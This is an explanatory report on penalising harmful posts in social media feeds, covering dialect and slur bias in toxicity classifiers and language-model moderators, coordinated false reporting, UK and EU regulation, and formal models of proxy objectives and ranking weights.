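Toxicity classifiers can misjudge people by how they write, much as TikTok's moderators judged people by how they looked. Two 2019 studies showed this for African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Sap and co-authors (2019) found that features of this dialect were associated with higher toxicity ratings in widely used training data. Models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and found racial bias in every one.

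Tweets by different groups may also differ in content, so a higher rate of flags doesn't prove error. Davidson and his co-authors partly addressed this by comparing tweets that contained the same keyword, and the gap mostly persisted. A classifier trained on experts' labels also had a gap, flagging tweets in the dialect as sexist almost twice as often as other tweets.

The people who label the training data are one source of the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study with 641 raters, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. The study also tested Perspective, the classifier used in several of the browser experiments. Its scores for anti-Black language were closer to those of raters who held more racist beliefs.

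Even when all the training data is labelled correctly, a model can learn to treat an identity term such as "gay" as a sign of abuse if the word appears mostly in abusive examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research on this problem, including a study in which many prominent American drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The queens insult each other affectionately, partly as practice in coping with hostility. In another test, four models passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. The models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained plenty of it.

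Commercial services had the same weaknesses in 2024. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Jigsaw. All of them tended to flag reclaimed slurs and posts arguing against hate, and they missed a lot of hate that used no slurs. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. On the collection these statements came from, Jigsaw's Perspective flagged only about 1% of the harmless material but missed three quarters of the hate.

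Hartmann and colleagues point out that some of these errors come from the cut-off, not the underlying score. A feed that multiplies the score by a weight avoids the cut-off, but it still penalizes harmless posts about Jews more if those posts get higher scores.

### Language models as classifiers

Platforms are now replacing such classifiers with large language models, which can apply a written policy. These models were trained on far more varieties of English, so they might handle dialect better. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models in early 2026 with pairs of messages that had the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. Differences in what the groups write about therefore can't explain the results.

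Eighteen of the 19 models called the African American English versions toxic more often, by nine percentage points on average. If a feed halved the score of every message labelled toxic, about nine more of every 100 messages in African American English would lose half their score because of the dialect. All 19 models also judged these versions angrier, by 15 points on average. One of them was Grok-3-mini, a small model from the company whose newer Grok models label posts on X. Törnberg wrote only 20 pairs of messages for this part and doesn't report how many of the toxicity gaps were statistically significant, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But its direction is unlikely to be due to chance, because 18 models agree, even allowing for similar training data.

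*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found the same tendency in models that detect emotions. The best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English than in standard English, and two models based on GPT-4o-mini missed joy about four times as often. A feed that used such a model to demote "outrage" would demote some people whose posts weren't angry.

Reclaimed slurs are even harder for automated systems to judge. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared the judgements of eight language-model systems with those of annotators from the communities concerned, using 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Overall, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero. About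 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every post as reclaimed would have been more accurate than almost all of the systems.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the community, which is information a feed often doesn't have. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it to check requests to chatbots. Several of the models were also about two years old when the paper appeared. These limitations make the exact ranking of the systems doubtful, but judging these words is still difficult because their meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

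### Attempts to correct the classifiers

Researchers first tried to fix the labels. When Sap and co-authors told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of such methods, warns that knowing the dialect can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. The survey describes an automatic alternative, in which a language model rewrites a tweet in standard English and the original is labeled non-toxic if the rewritten version is. Another method corrects for two-word phrases that are too closely associated with one label in the training data. It reduced bias against tweets in African American English for models trained on two of the common datasets.

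*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposes adversarial training. One part of the system learns to recognise abuse while another learns to predict the dialect from the same internal data, and the training rewards the first part for making that prediction difficult. The paper measures bias by how often the model flags harmless text in the dialect. This is the right measure of unfair penalties, but a model can improve on it simply by flagging less text.

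With language models, the easiest remedy is to add an explanation to the instructions. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Four systems became better at recognising reclaimed posts, two became worse, and two others couldn't take such instructions. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang regard this as a general drop in sensitivity that makes the model more likely to miss real abuse. However, the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the definitions may have helped the model a little in telling the two apart.

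Calibration by group can also reduce false alarms at the expense of missing more abuse. Suppose 1,000 posts in a dialect include 50 abusive ones, and a classifier flags 40 of these along with 190 harmless posts. The platform raises the cut-off for this dialect until only 95 harmless posts are flagged, but the classifier now catches only 30 abusive posts. Ninety-five harmless posts are spared, and ten more abusive ones escape the penalty. Many of those ten will be aimed at other speakers of the dialect, so the change also harms the community it helps. Sabadin and colleagues make this general point, and add that a language can look fairly treated if nobody counts the missed abuse. For example, a system that flags nothing in Tagalog has no false alarms in that language but misses all the abuse.

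A platform that uses probabilities instead of a cut-off can calibrate them separately for each group, which removes the average excess penalty on a dialect. But if the model can't distinguish friendly from hostile uses of a slur, it gives every post that contains the slur roughly the same estimate, and friendly posts are still penalized because of hostile ones. To calibrate by group, the platform also has to guess each author's dialect or ethnicity, which is sensitive information.

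Models that were better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones would avoid the trade-off. Sabadin and colleagues propose models that recognise what a message does, such as demanding money or asking a child to keep a secret, instead of the words it contains. They haven't tested this, because the necessary test sets don't exist yet. They tested five existing systems in 11 languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than individual native speakers at separating harmful posts from harmless ones that resemble them.

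### Organised reports

A penalty based on reports doesn't need a classifier that understands slurs, but it depends on who does the reporting, and some people report others to silence them. In *Reporting for Duty*, Grossman, Ewald and colleagues (2020) examined a network based in Pakistan that urged its members to report critics of Islam, the government and the military, as well as people from the Ahmadi religious minority. Some posts named up to 80 profiles at once. Facebook suspended the network in August 2020.

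The network claimed more than 200 successes, and Grossman and colleagues identified 208 targeted profiles that were no longer online, but they couldn't establish that the reports were the cause. Many of these profiles had deliberately insulting names that broke Facebook's rules anyway, and two prominent targets, a human rights activist and an Ahmadi association, were still online.

Meta and Twitter both acted against similar campaigns in the same month of 2021. Meta removed a Vietnamese network that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government, according to Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*. Twitter suspended 268 accounts that had used copyright complaints against Tanzanian activists, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. Besides governments' supporters, fans on the Chinese platform Weibo have organised reports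 against their idols' critics, in a case cited by *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts.

These cases don't reveal what share of all reports is dishonest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015), a study of the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers, found little abuse of the report button. The number of reports a user filed correlated strongly with the number the site upheld. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation would be perfect even if the site upheld exactly three in ten of each user's reports. Reports can also be biased in a subtler way, without coordination. If people with racist beliefs find African American English more toxic when they label it for researchers, they may also report it more often.

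### Whether a prediction for each viewer protects the target

X calculates its penalty for predicted reports separately for each viewer, which gives some protection to people targeted by hostile reporting. If the model learns that a hostile group reports an activist's posts, it can rank those posts lower in that group's own feeds, which does the activist little harm.

How well this works depends on whether the model can distinguish the group from everyone else. Suppose people see the activist's posts a million times and file 200 honest reports, a rate of 0.02%. A campaign then adds 2,000 false ones. If the model separates the campaigners from other viewers, its estimate for those other viewers stays at 0.02%, and the penalty is 0.047 at X's August 2026 weight of −234. If it averages over everybody, the estimate rises to about 0.22% and the penalty to 0.51. The calm post in the earlier example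 gained 0.095 from all its positive predictions, so a penalty of 0.51 would push it far down the ranking.

A real model probably does something in between, because it infers a viewer's behaviour from that of similar viewers. The viewers most similar to the campaigners may be those who live in the same country, speak the same language and follow the same news. These are also the people a Pakistani or Vietnamese activist most wants to reach. Without access to the live model, outsiders can't check how far the damage spreads.

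Predictions for each viewer also don't protect against a moderator's mistake. If a campaign leads a moderator to wrongly find that an account broke the rules, Facebook can take that violation into account when ranking the author's later posts for any viewer.

Platforms try to limit the damage from mass reporting by removing the networks behind it and by giving some users' reports more weight than others. Meta defines mass reporting as an effort to get accounts or content wrongly taken down, a definition that doesn't mention posts that only lose reach. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), some survey respondents wanted platforms to verify that each report comes from a human without a political agenda. Checking that a human sent each report would not have stopped the Vietnamese network, which relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts.

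A more promising method is to weight each report by how often moderators upheld the person's earlier ones, so that reports from a campaigner with a long record of false complaints would soon count for little. But this could also discount honest victims, since Bejar testified that most of the problems Facebook users reported broke no rule. A girl who repeatedly reports cruel but permitted comments would end up with the same low weight as a campaigner. A platform could avoid this by lowering the weight of reports only when they show signs of coordination, such as many accounts reporting the same targets within minutes. There is no good public evidence on how well either method works in a feed.

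### Penalties that authors can't see

Annika learned from journalists that she was on TikTok's list. In the weeks before the article appeared, she had gained 4,000 followers and thought her videos were reaching more people, but she couldn't find out whether TikTok had dropped the list. Most creators whose reach changes can't find out why either. A fall in views may come from a penalty, a weaker video or a change in what everyone else is posting.

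Creators have to guess what the platforms penalise. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of disabled creators in which wrongful moderation of disability-related content led to self-censorship, and some people withdrew from the platforms. Creators in such studies describe what they believe happened to them, and they may be wrong, but the belief still affects their behaviour. Someone who thinks the word "autism" reduces her audience will avoid it whether or not the platform penalises it.

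Self-censorship can make a biased classifier worse. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a certain identity term and 100 of them are hostile. If half of the friendly authors stop using the term, 550 posts remain, and the hostile share rises from 10% to 18%. A classifier retrained on these posts is likely to give the term more weight as a warning sign, which gives the remaining authors a stronger reason to avoid it.

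Lost income is harder to establish. Creators who earn money from views or sponsors lose some of it when their reach shrinks, and the YouTube creators who said the crackdown on cheaply made AI videos hurt them too may well be right. But calculating the loss requires knowing how many people a video would have reached without the penalty. The platform could find out by lifting the penalty for a random sample of videos, while creators can only compare one month's results with the previous month's.

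Notices and appeals are the usual remedy. X shows some users the labels on their posts, Instagram lets creators look up their status and appeal, and EU law gives authors a right to notice of certain restrictions. A notice at least tells people that they have been restricted, so they don't have to guess. Hartmann and colleagues point to research in which consistent moderation increased people's trust, but that doesn't show that the decisions became more accurate.

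Appeals correct only the errors that somebody contests. In the earlier YouTube example, the classifier wrongly demoted 9,900 harmless videos. If 5% of their authors appealed and won every time, 9,405 videos would stay demoted. The authors who appeal are also likely to be those with the most time and the most at stake, so a classifier retrained on successful appeals would improve mainly for them. If an appeal takes a week to succeed, the video's audience has already moved on to other posts.

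A platform can draw a random sample of demoted posts from each group, without waiting for complaints, and ask people who know the dialect or community to judge them, as Chance and Chang did with reclaimed slurs. If 10% of one group's demotions are mistaken and 20% of another's, about 200 posts from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Finding the abuse that a classifier misses takes far more work because it is scattered among the very large number of unflagged posts.

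## British and European rules on harm in recommendations

Laws in Britain and the European Union now limit platforms' freedom to choose whether to penalise harmful posts. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends specific measures for this, three of which apply to recommender systems. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and justify how they respond.

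### What Ofcom's code asks of children's feeds

The British duties towards children took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* divides harmful content into three classes. "Primary priority content" is pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. "Priority content" includes abuse, incitement to hatred, bullying and violence. "Non-designated content" is other material that a platform has identified as harmful to children in its risk assessment.

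Platforms should keep primary priority content out of children's feeds altogether, without waiting for a moderator's decision, because the measure applies to any post "indicated potentially to be primary priority content" by the information available. That information can include tags, user reports, negative feedback and moderators' decisions that other posts by the same account were harmful. If moderators review the post and clear it, the platform may recommend it again. *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that the recommender measures were tighter than in Ofcom's draft, and that an Ofcom official said platforms had to go beyond content already flagged as harmful.

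For the other two classes, a platform can either exclude a post or give it "a low degree of prominence". The platform should consider its findings about different age groups, so a 17-year-old may see posts that it hides from a 13-year-old.

The third measure lets children give negative feedback on recommended posts. The platform should then remove the post from that child's feed and make similar posts less likely to appear. Other users should not be able to see who gave the feedback or how many people did. The code doesn't specify how much less likely similar posts must become, so even a button as weak as YouTube's "not interested" button was in Mozilla's experiment would arguably satisfy the wording.

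The first two measures apply to services of any size that children are likely to use, if they have a recommender and at least a medium risk of the relevant content. The feedback measure applies only to services with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK and at least two such risks. All three protect everyone in the UK whom the service hasn't identified as an adult through a "highly effective" age check.

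The measures cover bullying less fully than the other harms. Even a high risk of bullying doesn't by itself bring a service under the second or third measure, perhaps because software recognises bullying so poorly. If another risk brings a service under the second measure, that measure covers priority content in general, including bullying. The platform should then rank a post that ridicules a pupil lower in every child's feed, including classmates' feeds.

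### Enforcement in 2026

In March 2026, Ofcom called on six large services to strengthen their protection of children. In May, Ofcom (2026) reported that TikTok and YouTube had failed to commit to any significant changes to their feeds, which both companies considered already safe for children. Meta promised to extend to Facebook the limits that Instagram places on what teenagers see. Ofcom called this encouraging but thought it was too early to tell whether the change would reduce harm.

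Ofcom contradicted TikTok and YouTube with survey results. In a four-week period, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 had encountered harmful content, a figure that had changed little since the duties took effect. Of these children, 35% (about a quarter of the whole age group) recalled seeing such content while scrolling their feed. Among secondary school pupils who had seen harmful content, 53% recalled seeing it on TikTok and 36% on YouTube.

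These figures show that the problem persists, but they don't establish whether a particular platform broke the rules. The platform percentages depend partly on how many children use each service and for how long. The code also permits some priority content to stay in the feed at low prominence, so a child may see it on a service that complies. The 73% is a share of children, so a child who saw 10 harmful posts instead of 20 after a new penalty would still count as exposed.

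On 16 July Ofcom opened a formal investigation into TikTok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026), it will examine the systems that should keep harmful content from children and the methods TikTok uses to identify which users are children. Ofcom was concerned that age inference models, which estimate a user's age, may have failed to identify a significant proportion of children. The feed measures would not protect these children, since a 13-year-old misclassified as an adult gets an adult's feed. Ofcom stressed that it had reached no conclusion. It promised an update in October, but no decision against TikTok appears to have followed by late November.

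Meanwhile the government had announced a ban on social media for under-16s. In August, Griffiths (2026) reminded companies in an open letter, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, that the plan didn't change their current duties. Even under a ban, the feed measures would matter for 16- and 17-year-olds and for younger children who get past the age checks.

### Proposals for further measures

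Ofcom recommended in October that the government move two kinds of content from the non-designated class to the priority class. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) describes them as posts that shame particular body types and posts that glamorise depression or hopelessness. The recommended treatment in the feed would not change, because the second measure already covers non-designated content that a platform has identified. But a platform that has not identified such posts on its service currently has little to do, and the change would close that gap. It would still not cover many of the posts that made teenagers in Instagram's survey feel worse about themselves, since a flattering holiday photo, for example, can have that effect without shaming anyone.

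The next change is a set of amended codes that the government laid before Parliament on 16 November, under which services should keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while they assess it, according to Murray (2026) in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures come into force 21 days after Ofcom issues them. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

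For adults, Ofcom has proposed settings instead of penalties. LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026) describes a draft code under which users could exclude certain content from their feed or blur it. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* also describes a filter for posts from unverified accounts. Like Facebook's settings, these controls would do little for the person a hostile post is about.

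### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's heaviest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, these platforms must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the recommender contributes to each risk. The law lists testing and adapting the recommender among the possible remedies, but doesn't explicitly require platforms to demote anything.

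Article 27 applies to a wider group of platforms, excluding only small companies. These platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This requires much less detail than publishing the weights. A platform could write that it considers predicted replies and predicted reports, and that replies usually matter more, without revealing whether a reply counts twice or fifty times as much as a report. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. That feed couldn't use a penalty predicted from the viewer's past behaviour, but it could still use a classifier's judgement of the post.

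Unlike Ofcom's recommender measures, Article 17 requires a platform to tell the author, and give reasons, when it restricts a post's visibility because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. The law expressly counts demotion as such a restriction. The author can then complain to the platform or go to an independent dispute body. But Article 17 covers only some of the penalties described so far. When X ranks a post lower because it predicts that one viewer might report it, X hasn't decided that the post breaks a rule, so the author probably has no right to a notice. The same may be true when YouTube demotes a borderline video that its rules allow, unless its terms provide for the demotion.

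### The Commission's cases

In January 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and to preserve documents about later changes to it. A year later the Commission extended its investigation to X's planned move to a recommender based on Grok. It had fined X €120 million in December 2025 over the blue checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for how it ranks posts.

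The Commission's most specific criticism of a feed came in February 2026, when it made a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender made the app addictive, and that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk to users' health. It thought the existing screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that TikTok needed to change the app's basic design, including the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings as false. After a preliminary finding, a company can reply or offer changes before the Commission decides.

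A harm penalty on individual posts wouldn't answer this criticism, since a feed of harmless videos can also keep a child awake. In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the Commission deals more directly with how posts are ranked. It advises platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see and less on inferences from their behaviour, and to prevent repeated exposure to content that could harm them. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their duties towards minors.

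### What the rules leave to the platform

| | Ofcom's children's code | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Categories in the Act, and others the platform identifies | Risks the platform identifies within broad groups |
| Size of the penalty | Exclusion for the worst categories, otherwise exclusion or "low prominence" | The platform's choice, if it can justify it |
| Check on the effect | Internal assurance at large services with several risks | Yearly independent audit of the largest platforms |
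| Notice to a demoted author | Not part of the recommender measures | Yes, for illegal content or broken terms |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Ofcom's code is more definite about the worst material because it calls for exclusion, so platforms have no penalty weight to choose. It calls for low prominence for other harmful material but doesn't define the term. If a teenager watches 200 short videos in an evening and the platform moves a violent one from fifth place to fiftieth, the video is less prominent but the teenager still sees it. The code does refer to a post's place in the feed rather than its score, so a platform couldn't comply by halving the score of a post that stays at the top.

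The code recommends that platforms act on information "reasonably available" to them, but it doesn't recommend any specific detection technology for these measures. A company with a poor classifier therefore has fewer posts to act on than a company with a good one. The November amendments recommend automated detection of previously unidentified child abuse images, and Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such technology to other harms.

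Under the DSA, a platform that finds little risk in its own assessment needs to do little about it. The Commission can reject the assessment, as it provisionally did with TikTok's, but it needs evidence about a system that the company knows far better. KGI could compare YouTube's risk reports with internal documents only because American litigation had made those documents public.

### How to measure whether a penalty works

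Ofcom commissioned a study of this problem before the British law passed. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with specialists and distinguishes three kinds of method. A platform can observe what it shows people, for example by measuring prevalence. It can also experiment on real or simulated users, or ask users what they have seen, through diaries or short questions at random times.

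Only experiments show directly whether a design choice changed exposure. The other methods describe what happened, although surveys before and after a change give some indication of its effect. Howard and colleagues see little value in asking whether recommenders cause harm in general, since no two are the same, and they don't think anyone can say in the abstract which design choice is riskier. They conclude that each service has to test its own system, which fits the European approach better than it fits a fixed list of measures. They also advise repeating evaluations and letting outsiders observe or conduct them.

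By this standard, Ofcom's 73% is descriptive. It can't be used to tell whether the feed measures failed, platforms never applied them, or exposure would have risen without them. An experiment could distinguish these explanations, but in 2026 Ofcom also called on companies to stop testing products on children. A platform could meet both aims by introducing a stronger penalty for a random half of children first and for the rest a few weeks later, since every child would keep at least the old level of protection. Ofcom has not made such tests compulsory. It said in *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to illegal and harmful content* (2023) that the study would inform its policy but was not official guidance.

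Under the code, large services with several risks should have an internal function that checks whether their safety measures remain effective. Services that are large or have several risks should also establish how often harmful content occurs, so that they notice unusual increases. The code doesn't prescribe a measure of success, so one company could count views and another complaints.

### The objections and the regulators' replies

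In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) summarises critics' complaints about the British law, which include over-removal, chilling effects on small forums and overreaching age checks. In a feed, the restriction can affect many adults as well as children. Suppose 60% of a service's British users have not proved their age, and a classifier mistakes a post about recovering from an eating disorder for encouragement. The post disappears from the recommended feeds of all these users, many of whom may be adults. The new rule on suspected illegal content applies only temporarily, but a post can lose much of its audience among these users during even a short assessment.

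Ofcom relies on the code's safeguards to address these concerns. Adults can regain the unrestricted feed by passing an age check, moderators can clear a post, and users can complain that a service neglects free expression or privacy. These safeguards work better for viewers than for authors, because the code's definition of a content appeal mentions removal and restricted access but not lower prominence. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) argues that proportionality and free speech have become less prominent in the British debate as child protection has become central. In defence of the DSA, the Commission correctly notes that other laws, not the DSA, define which speech is illegal. However, the DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks also extends to lawful posts, and a cautious platform may demote more of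 them than the law requires.

Children's advocates worry about the opposite, that companies will follow procedures without making children safer. Commenting on Ofcom's draft codes on illegal content, 5Rights Foundation (2024) warned that companies could count as compliant without achieving the desired outcome, and wanted them to keep improving their measures until they achieved it. Its report *Enforcing the Online Safety Act for Children* (2024) added that writing down what the industry already does would not be enough. The objection is reasonable because the Act treats a service that implements the recommended measures as complying with the corresponding duties. If a platform implemented them and children still saw as much harmful content as before, Ofcom would probably have to amend the code before it could demand more.

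A platform may use other measures instead, but it has to record how they meet the duties, which creates more paperwork without guaranteeing a better result. Ofcom has responded that it won't rely on companies' own accounts. It has sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube binding requests for information, and in May it said it was considering independent audits and remote inspections in which it could watch their algorithms running.

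Supporters of the Act also find Ofcom too slow and too cautious. It consulted on its additional safety measures in June 2025, and the resulting amendments reached Parliament almost 17 months later. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear from the companies, but that it is looking for ways to work faster. Smith thinks this fairly describes what happens when a law leaves the details to a regulator. These procedures delay stricter feed measures, but they also let people object before such measures demote lawful posts.

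## Three formal models of penalising a proxy for harm

The experiments above show what particular penalties did on particular platforms. Mathematical models leave out most of a real feed's detail, which lets researchers find problems that come from a penalty's design and would remain even with good data and a well-meaning company. Of the three models in this section, one deals with an objective that omits something people value, one with the choice of weights, and one with recommendations that change people's tastes.

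### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when a system that optimises an incomplete objective makes people worse off. One of their examples is a feed whose designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each attribute has a level, and the total value is the sum of the four levels. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100.

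The feed does best when all four attributes are at a level of 5, for a total of 20. But revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer may include only some of the attributes in the objective. The system then shifts attention away from the omitted attributes until they get none.

| Attributes in the objective | Level of each | Level of the omitted ones | Total value |
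|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same two and well-being | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | – | 20 |

Adding a harm penalty is like moving from the first row to the second. The total rises from 14.1 to 17.3, but diversity still falls to zero because the penalty doesn't measure it.

The feed may also improve before it gets worse. Suppose it starts in chronological order, with revenue and engagement quality each at 1 and diversity and well-being each at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention to the two attributes in its objective, the total rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1. The sum of the two measured attributes rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so a company that tracked only this sum would not notice when the feed started getting worse.

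Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results about this kind of system. The first is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, which may still be tolerable. The second, stronger result is that under certain conditions, optimisation eventually pushes the total value below any given level, however low.

For this to happen, people must always prefer more of each attribute, and each attribute must use up some of a limited resource. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The system must also optimise its objective as far as possible, though any algorithm will do. Finally, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, for any given value, the possible states with at least that value must form a closed and bounded set. This holds, for example,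 when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes.

The loss in the feed example is limited because the constraint uses squares. Pushing well-being below zero would take up attention instead of freeing it, so the total stops falling at 14.1.

Real feeds also stop short of the limit, because engineers keep changing the weights and hold back changes that do badly in tests. Some improvements to real feeds also require no trade-off. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, misinformation fell and activity stayed the same, which could happen in the model only if the system still had unused resources. The theorem is therefore a better guide to what a very powerful optimiser would do than to how much damage today's feeds cause.

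### Protecting what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is safe but may achieve little. In the feed that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, so the total would stay at 16. A designer would also have to protect many attributes without knowing what they all are.

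The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. At each check, the designer includes the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5. The designer should then stop the system. These revisions reliably improve the total if the system wastes no resources and the designer checks often relative to how fast the system changes the feed.

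Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The system repeatedly trades the attribute that adds the most value for its resources against the one that adds the least, while holding the others constant. Starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, it could trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement quality.

To revise the objective, a platform has to assess well-being, the attribute it found hardest to measure, but only at each check and not for every post. A survey of a few thousand users can't produce a score for each post, but engineers can use it to see that bad experiences are becoming more common and that the weights should change. Surveys and long-running holdout groups are therefore worth having even if predictions based on them are too inaccurate to use in the ranking.

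### How large a weight should be

A platform that counts a sign of harm in its ranking must decide how much weight to give it. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) derives the best weights in a model with one user and two producers. On reflection, the user would value one producer's post more than the other's. The platform ranks the two posts by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, such as clicks and likes, and the user benefits when the more valuable post comes first.

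Each behaviour has three properties. Its value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to do it with the better post than with the worse one. Its noisiness is the variance in the platform's predictions of it across models trained on different samples of data. Its strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to induce it artificially, for example with a misleading headline.

For the user, the best weight on a behaviour is proportional to

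value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

All weights in the model are zero or positive, so it has to penalise predicted reports by rewarding the chance that the user will not report the post.

This invented example applies the formula to harm penalties. Suppose a user has a 0.3% chance of reporting the worse of two posts and a 0.2% chance of reporting the better one. If surveyed, the user would have a 25% chance of calling the worse post a bad experience and a 15% chance of saying the same of the better one. The typical error in the table is the standard deviation of each prediction, which is the square root of its variance.

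| Prediction | Gap between the posts | Typical error | Best weight | Better post comes first if the platform uses only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 76% of the time |
| No bad experience in a survey | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15.6 | 81% of the time |

The survey prediction is the better guide, but its weight is 64 times smaller than the report prediction's because reports are much rarer. Their rarity is also the main reason X gives reports such a large weight. With the best weights, the better post comes first 87% of the time. With equal weights this falls to 81%, the same as without any report data, because the differences in predicted reports are too small to matter.

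The formula also shows how a platform should adjust its weights as its predictions improve. Survey answers can be very faithful but are scarce, so predictions of them are noisy. If doubling the number of answers halves the variance, the best weight on the survey prediction doubles. The bigger problem with reports is low faithfulness. If people who are bullied rarely report it, cruel posts may draw hardly more reports than harmless ones, and predicted reports will be a poor guide to harm however much data the platform collects.

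People often mute an author because they are bored or see too many posts, so a mute is better evidence that a post was unwanted than that it did harm. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but errors in predicting mutes and reports probably tend to coincide, since the same model may make both predictions from the behaviour of the same annoyed users. A platform that applied the formula separately to mutes and reports would partly count the same evidence twice.

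### What producers do about the weights

Milli and colleagues also let the two producers respond to the weights. Each can put effort into making a behaviour more likely without improving the post. Both put in the same amount, so their efforts cancel out and the order of the posts doesn't change. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on how easily producers can manipulate a behaviour. But producers do better if the platform relies on behaviours that are hard to manipulate, because they waste less effort keeping up with each other.

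Noise in the predictions can help or hurt producers. Manipulation isn't worth the effort when predictions are very noisy, because the order is mostly luck, or when they are very precise, because a little manipulation won't change the order. Producers are most tempted to manipulate when the noise is moderate.

The conclusion that users don't need signals that are hard to manipulate is the least safe one to apply to a real feed, because it assumes that manipulation never changes what a post is worth to the user. If a political party attracts more comments by attacking its opponents more often, as several European parties told Facebook they had done, readers get worse posts even if every party does the same. The model also leaves out campaigns that file false reports to lower somebody else's score, because it only lets producers raise their own.

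Milli and colleagues tested the formula on data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. They used six reactions, including "love" and "angry", and assumed that a "love" meant the user valued the link. The more closely another reaction correlated with "love", the more value they gave it. They calculated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the following month's most viewed links. The resulting ranking had more value for users than one that ignored noise or one that used Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. It also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites.

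The gain in user value depends on the assumption about "love", which would count a heart under a false but touching story as value. The results on misinformation and quality are stronger evidence because they rely on fact-checkers and expert ratings of the sites. But the test had no data on reports or mutes, and it can't show how readers or publishers would have reacted because no users saw the new ranking.

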